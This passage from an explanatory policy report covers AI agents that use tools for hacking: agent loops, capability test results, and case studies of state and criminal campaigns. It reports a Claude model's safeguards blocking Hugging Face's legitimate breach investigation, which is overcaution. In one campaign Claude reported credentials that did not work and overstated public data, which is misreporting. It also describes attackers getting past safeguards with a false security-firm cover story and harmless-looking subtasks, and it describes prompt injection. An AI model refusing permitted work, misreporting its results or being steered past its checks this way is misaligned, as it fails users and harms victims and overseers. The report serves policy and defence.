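# AI agents that use tools: hacking capability and the law

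## What an AI agent is and how a break-in proceeds

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can search a website, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and it may do all this before anyone looks at the result. Companies use agents to write software, process expense claims and answer customers. Security specialists and criminals both use them to look for weaknesses in computer networks.

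Someone breaking into a network runs a program, reads the output and uses it to choose the next program, so an AI agent that can run programs can do some or all of the job. The legal difficulty is that several parties may be involved. One company trains the model, another may build the agent on top of it, and a third may run it. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, most policy debate still centres on the model. The main open question is whether duties on a model's maker have any effect on the agents that other people build and run with it.

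Official definitions of an agent are fairly similar. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US federal standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. The notice excludes chatbots that are not set up to act autonomously. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the DRCF, the joint forum of four British regulators, treats a system that looks up information as an agent only if it uses that information in a loop of planning and acting. The DRCF's definition is broader in one respect, because it includes systems with no language model.

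### The agent loop

An imaginary twelve-person firm sells security tests. Its product is an agent that tries to break into a client's network and then reports how it got in, so the client can close the gaps. The firm has no model of its own, so it pays a large AI developer for access to one over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The firm's newest client is a chain of dental clinics that wants to know whether an outsider could reach its patient records.

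A test runs like this:

1. An employee of the firm types in the goal. The firm's software, the scaffold, sends it to the model together with a list of the tools on offer and the format for using each one.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details it needs. Here it might request a scan of one of the clinics' servers.
3. The scaffold runs the scan.
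4. The scaffold adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model produces another tool call in the light of that output, and the cycle repeats until it replies with an ordinary message instead.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. The loop can also end early if the model refuses to continue, which Anthropic's software reports as one possible reason for stopping. A model's training can therefore lead it to halt a job partway through, no matter who built the agent.

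The model produces a request to use a tool, and other software always carries it out, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The customer's software handles most tools, and Anthropic's servers handle a few, such as web search. So when the testing firm's agent scans a clinic server, the firm's computers do the scanning, and the model developer's machines produce only text.

Codex sends the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls, with every new request. An agent that works this way gives the developer's servers a running account of the job. Developers do not always keep this account. Bolin explains that OpenAI does not store the data of customers who have opted for "zero data retention".

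### What the scaffold adds

Engineers often call the scaffold a harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, defines it as the infrastructure between a model's output and any action in the outside world. The harness is separate from the environment, which consists of the files, browsers and networks in which the agent acts.

Without tools, the testing firm's model could explain how a scanner works but could not scan anything. Memory matters more as a job gets longer. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and hundreds of scan results will exceed that limit. Scaffolds therefore save long outputs to disk and replace older parts of the conversation with a summary. Liu warns that this can damage the record of what an agent did, particularly when the model's supplier writes the summary in a form the customer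 cannot read.

Permissions determine which tool calls are carried out. Anthropic lets users of its own products mark each type of action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. The testing firm's scaffold might hold a list of the addresses that the clinics have agreed to expose, and block calls to any other address. If such a rule exists only in the model's instructions, the model can break it, either by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A web page could, for example, contain instructions to attack a different site. Enforcing rules in software avoids this reliance on the model, but software limits also have gaps. The sandbox in Codex, which restricts file and network access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

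Every harness that Liu reviewed limits time and spending by capping the number of times the loop may run. Without a cap, an agent can drift or repeat itself at great expense before anyone notices.

The same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, depending on what it is connected to. A model with only a text box can only talk, but one that runs in a loop with a command line and a set of passwords can change things on other people's machines. Where an agent runs also affects how much harm it can do, because it can reach far more from a laptop inside a company network than from a personal phone. The DRCF paper sets out five levels of autonomy, from a tool that acts only on request to an "autonomous actor" that manages resources with little human help.

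The scaffold also affects how well a model performs. Liu cites an early demonstration in which an iterative loop raised the score of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test. That was higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. The test covered ordinary programming, not hacking, and newer models may gain less or more. But the result supports Liu's conclusion that evaluators should test a model and its scaffold together, which is a problem for a model developer who has never seen the testing firm's scaffold.

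### How an intrusion proceeds

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The definition in NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* covers weak procedures and controls as well as faulty code. A guessable password counts, as does a legitimate feature that attackers can misuse, such as the small programs people embed in office documents. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is an update that repairs one.

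A zero-day is a software flaw for which no fix exists when attackers or researchers find it. Official wordings differ slightly: NIST's glossary defines a *zero day attack* by whether the flaw was previously unknown, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has stressed the lack of an immediately available fix. In November 2024 the NCSC and its allies listed the 15 vulnerabilities that attackers had most routinely exploited in 2023, and attackers had first used most of them as zero-days. Even after a patch is released, each owner still has to install it. Once a flaw becomes public, reusable exploits for it spread, and they work on every unpatched machine.

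The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) divides an attack into four stages, and the model is old but still serviceable:

- **Survey.** The attacker studies the target: its staff, its internet-facing computers, the software on them and any likely weaknesses.
- **Delivery.** The attacker gets into a position to use a weakness, for example by connecting to an online service or sending an email with a malicious attachment.
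- **Breach.** The attacker exploits the weakness and gains access without authorisation.
- **Affect.** The attacker does what they came to do, such as copying records, redirecting payments or shutting systems down. This often means exploring the network first and taking over more powerful accounts.

Defenders today mostly use a finer-grained scheme called ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, lists fifteen aims an intruder may have. Several recur throughout the literature on AI and hacking: reconnaissance (gathering information), initial access (getting in), privilege escalation (gaining higher-level permissions), lateral movement (passing from one machine to others) and exfiltration (stealing data). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version added techniques that use AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach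 of Mexican government infrastructure. None of the fifteen aims is specific to AI. An agent that breaks into a network needs a way in, higher-level permissions and a route to the data, just as a human intruder does.

Intrusions rarely go through the stages in order. An attacker who gets into a clinic receptionist's computer will survey the network again from there, because different parts of it may now be visible. A conventional scanner runs a fixed set of checks and leaves a person to interpret the results, whereas an agent's model interprets each result and uses it to choose the next step.

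### The people in the chain

| Role | In the example | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The large AI developer | The model's training and refusals, and who may have an account |
| Agent provider | The testing firm | The scaffold, including tools, permitted targets, limits and records |
| Deployer | The testing firm if it runs the test itself, or the clinic chain if it buys the agent and runs it | When the agent runs, on which systems and with which passwords |
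| User | The employee who types in the goal | The goal, and any approvals along the way |
| Victim | The owner of any system that the agent enters without permission, such as the company that hosts the clinics' booking site | Only the defences of their own system |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI makes both Codex and the models that usually power it. When different companies fill the roles, the law may also treat them separately. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent runs on another company's model, European regulators have two things to deal with, the model and the system around it. The British regulators worry about a "many hands problem", in which accountability fragments among model providers, system providers and deployers.

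The chain can also change after the agent goes on sale. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) observe in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that users can often swap the model inside a security-testing agent for another. A newer model may make the agent far more capable, and the people who built the scaffold have no control over the swap. The testing firm could switch to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If it ran that model on its own computers, the model's developer would receive no requests and would have no account to close.

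### Why testers and criminals use the same tools

The testing firm does penetration testing. A vulnerability assessment, which is usually automated, lists possible weaknesses. A penetration tester goes further and exploits a real one, because the client wants to know whether it leads to the patient records. The tester therefore needs the same things a criminal does, namely working exploits and ways of moving through a network. The NCSC paper counts software made for penetration testers among the off-the-shelf tools that attackers use.

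A penetration test differs from a break-in because the system's owner has given permission. Before a test, the client and tester agree on rules of engagement, which specify the systems the tester may touch and how. If the clinics have paid for a scan of their own server, the tester still needs the hosting company's permission to run the same scan on that company's server next to it, even though the two tool calls may differ by a single digit in an address.

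Controls on hacking tools tend to hinder legitimate security work. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. Security researchers objected that the rules hampered routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement the rules as first written, and the parties later narrowed their scope. Refusals by AI models can also hinder legitimate work. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with a Claude model, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work. Happe and colleagues recount that Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

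AI agents make some established security practices harder to apply. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can warn the software's maker and hold the exploit back until a patch is out, but someone who writes a general hacking agent has no particular company to warn. Agents also leave less to their users than older tools did. Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, put attacks within reach of many more people, but a person still had to choose a target and pick from a fixed set of attacks. Happe and colleagues argue that agents make the behaviour, the impact and the range of possible users all hard to predict, whereas earlier tools did this for only one or two of them. Requiring human approval of each step lets a well-meaning tester stop an accident, but it does not prevent misuse, because a criminal will approve the attack.

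The testing firm can check that permission exists by requiring a signed authorisation from the clinics before a test begins. The model developer sees only the text of the requests and results, so it has to trust its customer's account of who owns the target or vet the customer beforehand.

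## How tools and autonomy change what AI can do in a break-in

Offensive cyber capability is the chance that a particular setup reaches a particular goal on a particular network. The setup includes the model, its scaffold and tools, the access it starts with, the money it can spend and any people who help. The claim that a model "can hack a company" leaves out nearly all of this, so it is too vague to test or write into law.

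People also use the phrase to mean both uplift and autonomous capability. Uplift is how much more often, or how much sooner, a person succeeds with the AI than with a search engine and ordinary tools. Autonomous capability is how often the AI completes an operation after a person has supplied only the goal. Researchers need comparable groups of people working with and without the AI to measure uplift, but they can measure autonomous capability by starting the agent and seeing how far it gets.

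An AI agent can help with a break-in that it can't complete alone. If it can do every step of a 32-step break-in except the last, a criminal who can do that step can use the agent for the other 31. Full autonomy takes more than hacking skill. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Europe paper, that a lasting autonomous attacker would also have to set up servers, find money and computing power, coordinate its copies, and avoid detection and shutdown.

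The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that even the hardest of these exercises examine one skill at a time. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. The ranges measure autonomous capability, but neither kind of test measures uplift, which is how much a model helps a human attacker.

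### The same model with different tools and budgets

A model's results can change a great deal even when the model stays the same. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the US consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models as attackers on a live, corporate-style network. It based scores on the network's logs, not on what the models claimed to have done. Half of each score measured how well the model searched for flaws in compiled software, and the other half measured how far it got in an intrusion, once with a working password and once without.

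In Booz Allen's AI threat ranking, Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then ran Sonnet 5 with an attack harness, which is software built around the model for hacking. The Next Web reported the result under the title *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Starting access also mattered. Four models took full control of the network when they had an employee's password, but only Mythos did so without one. Booz Allen concludes that assessments should cover the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. The company sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in raising alarm, and a test of one model in one harness is thin evidence of how much a harness usually helps.

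AISI has cleaner evidence on budgets. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and developers charge by the token. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per narrow task so that it can compare models from different years. Its six longest tasks would each take a human expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under that cap, and when AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth every time as well. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the cap and AISI's simple scaffold both understate what models can do. AISI allows 100 million tokens on its ranges, and recent models were still improving when they reached that limit.

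Researchers have also kept the scaffold the same and changed the model. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of cochise, an existing hacking agent, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. The earlier rate must have been very low for such a large increase to be possible, but the increase did not require any improvements to cochise itself.

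A developer that tests its model with a plain scaffold and a modest budget therefore learns only the minimum that its customers will be able to do. Agent providers who add better tools find out the rest, which is a reason to place duties on whoever builds the agent. Some newer evidence favours duties on the model's maker instead, because a sufficiently capable model may need little from its scaffold. In a test that AISI published in December 2026, OpenAI's newest models built or repaired their own tools during the test. The person running the agent would still have to supply access and money.

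### The arithmetic of a 32-step break-in

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole operation succeeds with probability *p*³². If the agent may retry each failed step once, each step's probability of success becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)², because a step fails only when both attempts fail.

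| Success rate per step | All 32 steps, no retries | All 32 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent that looks reliable on any one task will usually fail at a long operation, but a small gain in reliability can sharply raise its chance of finishing. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10. Assuming no retries, the failure rate per step would only have to fall from 3.7% to 1.6% to produce that doubling. These exact figures deserve little weight because ten attempts is a small sample, and a true completion rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly produce three successes.

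The formula also treats all steps as equally hard, but real attempts tend to get stuck at particular steps. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. If a model lacks the skill a step requires, retrying will probably fail for the same reason. The cause of a stall is also hard to identify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that the model may lack the hacking skill for that step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

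An agent can retry failed steps with almost no risk on a network that nobody is watching. Suppose instead that defenders notice half of all failed attempts and shut the intruder out each time. An agent with a 95% success rate and one retry per step then gets through each step with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95), or about 97.4%. Its chance of completing all 32 steps falls from 92% to 43%. The steps are also no longer independent, because a single alert can undo many earlier successes. If defenders reset every password at step 20, the agent may have to start again.

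Criminals who don't care which company they hit can make up for a low success rate by attacking many. If an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into each of ten similar networks, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 97% chance of breaking into at least one. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so ten attempts would cost about $850.

### The AI Security Institute's results in 2026

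In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. The 73% figure is less precise than it looks because AISI has few expert-level tasks. A 70-task version of its suite includes only eight. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in a later AISI comparison with GPT-5.5, and that the gap between the two models was within the margin of error.

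AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a range with around 20 machines. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it averaged 22 across its ten attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that the model also struggled against a hardened, actively defended environment, but AISI's account describes no such test. The institute said its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

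Models then outgrew these tests within months.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
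| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview had different scores despite sharing a name. AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new release. Any rule under which a developer assesses a model only once, at launch, could leave such jumps unassessed.

AISI also tracks "time horizons". It estimates how long each narrow task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend. They solved the suite's longest tasks almost every time, so AISI could no longer measure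 their limit. By July, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the industry was redesigning its measurements.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defences. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated machine for administrators' work, protected internal traffic and automated security software on individual computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the range also differs from The Last Ones because its designers planted no route to the goal. The agents began with a network connection but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

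Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a fault in the test infrastructure stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the quickest run took about five hours. The agents formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different machines. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

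This largely answers the question that AISI left open in April. An agent can now take over a small network that has good automated defences but no one monitoring it. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's NCSC told all organisations that progress in frontier models had changed their risks.

### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had no security staff and no AI system doing their job. Based on the arithmetic, this omission could matter more than any other. An agent that runs for 15 hours and experiments on hardened services gives an alert team many chances to notice it. Nobody has shown how often a team would notice, or how well the Astra models would do if they had to avoid detection.

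A configuration error in the range's router also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The agents only had to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, whereas a thief would still have to find the valuable files and get them out.

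In other respects, it is hard to say whether a real company would be an easier or harder target. Zero Energy ran entirely on its own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services to check who is logging in. It also had no real users, who make mistakes, and none of the forgotten old machines that often give intruders a way into real networks.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates apply to single requests and don't measure what share of complete break-ins the refusals would prevent.

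According to AISI, the agents might have done even better with more money, stronger scaffolds or human guidance. Its test is the most demanding public test of autonomy, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Other benchmarks cover parts of an attack that a range can miss. ExploitBench, which features in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can produce a complete working exploit. FrontierCyber, a set of challenges from the testing company Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some challenges may require the model to discover a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor:

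| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular's labels evidently do not match how hard the challenges are for models, a common problem when people grade tests by human standards. The Elite challenges show that GPT-6 Astra still has limits on real products, even though it succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy.

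### How far open-weight models lag behind

Safeguards on closed models help defenders only until an open-weight model can do the same things, because any user can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The recent open-weight models that AISI tested rarely refused. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and comparing dates. The research group Epoch AI did this in October 2026 using its Cyber ECI, an index of models' cyber capabilities. According to its *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and the best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the lag in general capability at four months. Open-weight models may therefore be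 further behind in hacking than in other work, although the two estimates cover different periods.

AISI separately reached a similar figure. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like closed models four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The wider gap on the range is consistent with small weaknesses compounding over a long operation, but AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it had so few ranges. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

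In July AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December one open-weight model had matched them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than earlier ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag was about four months for Moonshot's customers and five for people who wanted to run the model themselves. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

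Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. But extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of finishing. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the best models of its time.

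A model that trails the leading ones by half a year can still produce exploits for software that millions of people use. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits need only one click from the victim. If the lag stays between four and seven months, a model that can solve Zero Energy will be available to download by about the middle of 2027.

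## Attacks that people direct agents to carry out

Criminals and spies were using AI agents to break into companies and governments well before any model solved Zero Energy. People intended these attacks, unlike those in which an agent breaks in without human instruction. Some attackers asked a model for advice, some had an agent carry out the operation, and others planted text that diverted someone else's agent.

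### Advice, delegation and diversion

When a criminal only asks an AI model for advice, the model might write a fraudulent email or explain why a program failed, but the criminal still has to run the code, read the output and decide what to do next. Advice saves hours of research and fills gaps in knowledge, but an operation still needs almost as many people, because each can work on only one or two networks at a time.

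A criminal with a working scaffold can delegate the scanning, reading and retrying to an agent and supervise several intrusions at once. The criminal still needs enough skill to build a scaffold or find one to download, and to tell real results from false ones.

An attacker who diverts another person's agent by prompt injection may not need an agent of their own. The target's agent already has passwords and permissions, so the attacker only has to put instructions where it will read them. This can take little time and no staff. But the attacker needs to know roughly what the agent reads, and gains only the access that the owner has given the agent.

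Most known misuse of Claude has been closer to advice than to carrying out attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, covers 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 69% had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, usually malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network. Since 80% had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most apparently had an agent but used it to prepare for an attack rather than to carry one out.

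The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, as more people used Claude inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so their percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

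In the study, the attackers' own technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in risk. That fits the idea that AI makes up for missing skill, but nobody has comparable figures from before AI to show that skill used to matter more.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

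The operators built a framework that ran several copies of Claude Code and connected them to ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The framework also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Both tricks hid from Claude that the targets' owners had not agreed to any test. The activity lasted long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company banned accounts and notified the affected organisations.

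People chose the targets and then stepped in at a few points to decide whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

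Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the operations. These peaked at several a second, too fast for a person to have approved each one. The estimate leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

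Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, raises the possibility that these errors explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

Outside critics mostly criticised Anthropic's evidence and its claim of novelty. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (digital traces that help defenders recognise an attacker) and that defenders could already detect all the techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said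 outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to intervene.

Others doubted Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Daniel Card called the disclosure a "marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that the hackers wanted the publicity.

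Easterly's objection is the hardest to answer. A conventional scanner also performs several operations a second, so the campaign's speed shows that it was automated but not how much the model's judgement contributed. Outsiders needed the attackers' own files to determine that. A few months later, they obtained such files from a different attack.

### The Mexican breach and the water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Researchers at the company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the attack, leaving a forensic record that outsiders could study. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) contrasts this with the disputed November disclosure. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands on the government's computers, according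 to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. Gambit's figure makes Anthropic's earlier estimate more believable, although Anthropic estimated the share of tactical work, not of commands.

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* lists 195 million identities and tax records among the stolen data. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure can't be a count of living residents. Live Science attributes the breach to a small group, while SC Media and Check Point Research attribute it to one person.

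Another victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-written attack scripts. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had Claude plan the intrusion and write, test and improve the tools, and had the GPT models process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish.

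The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the industrial side, judged it a valuable target and researched ways in. It then ran an automated password-guessing attack, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the attempt had failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), by the journalist Yuqing Liu, also reports his view that AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" without necessarily inventing new attacks on industrial systems. Claude recognised the server's importance, which the attacker didn't know enough to do. People who direct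 an agent to carry out a break-in may therefore also be letting it help choose the target.

### Spies, criminals and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In these four, agents did much of the work:

| Attacker | What the agents did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
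| An operator whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage | Built malware, ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data | Chose each target and refined the workflows | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Nearly all the work of one large theft | Set general goals and made extortion demands | Took over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours |
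| A group that included two Chinese undergraduates | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock | Built the workflows and took part in some intrusions | Found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Reconnaissance, code review and checking of findings | Chose political targets and published stolen data | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. It also sees only what people do with Claude. Still, the cases support Anthropic's claim that an attack's sophistication is no longer evidence that a government was behind it. The activist worked alone and got into a third of the targets, a much higher share than the Chinese group did in 2025, although the activist's targets may have been easier. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable,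 its most capable models, so the attackers were using weaker ones.

In June 2026, the head of Google's threat intelligence group told a House committee that Google had found the first signs that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*).

People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. More autonomy didn't always lead to more harm. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step.

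Several attackers built their own scaffolds or downloaded public ones such as PentAGI, an open hacking framework. In those cases, a legal duty on agent providers would fall on the criminals, who would ignore it, or on volunteers who publish free software.

Attackers also used stolen API keys, the codes that give customers' software access to a model. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a law had required Anthropic to vet its customers, the owners of those keys might well have passed the checks. Anthropic could still have spotted the attacks from the requests, but it would first have traced them to an innocent firm.

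### Diverting someone else's agent

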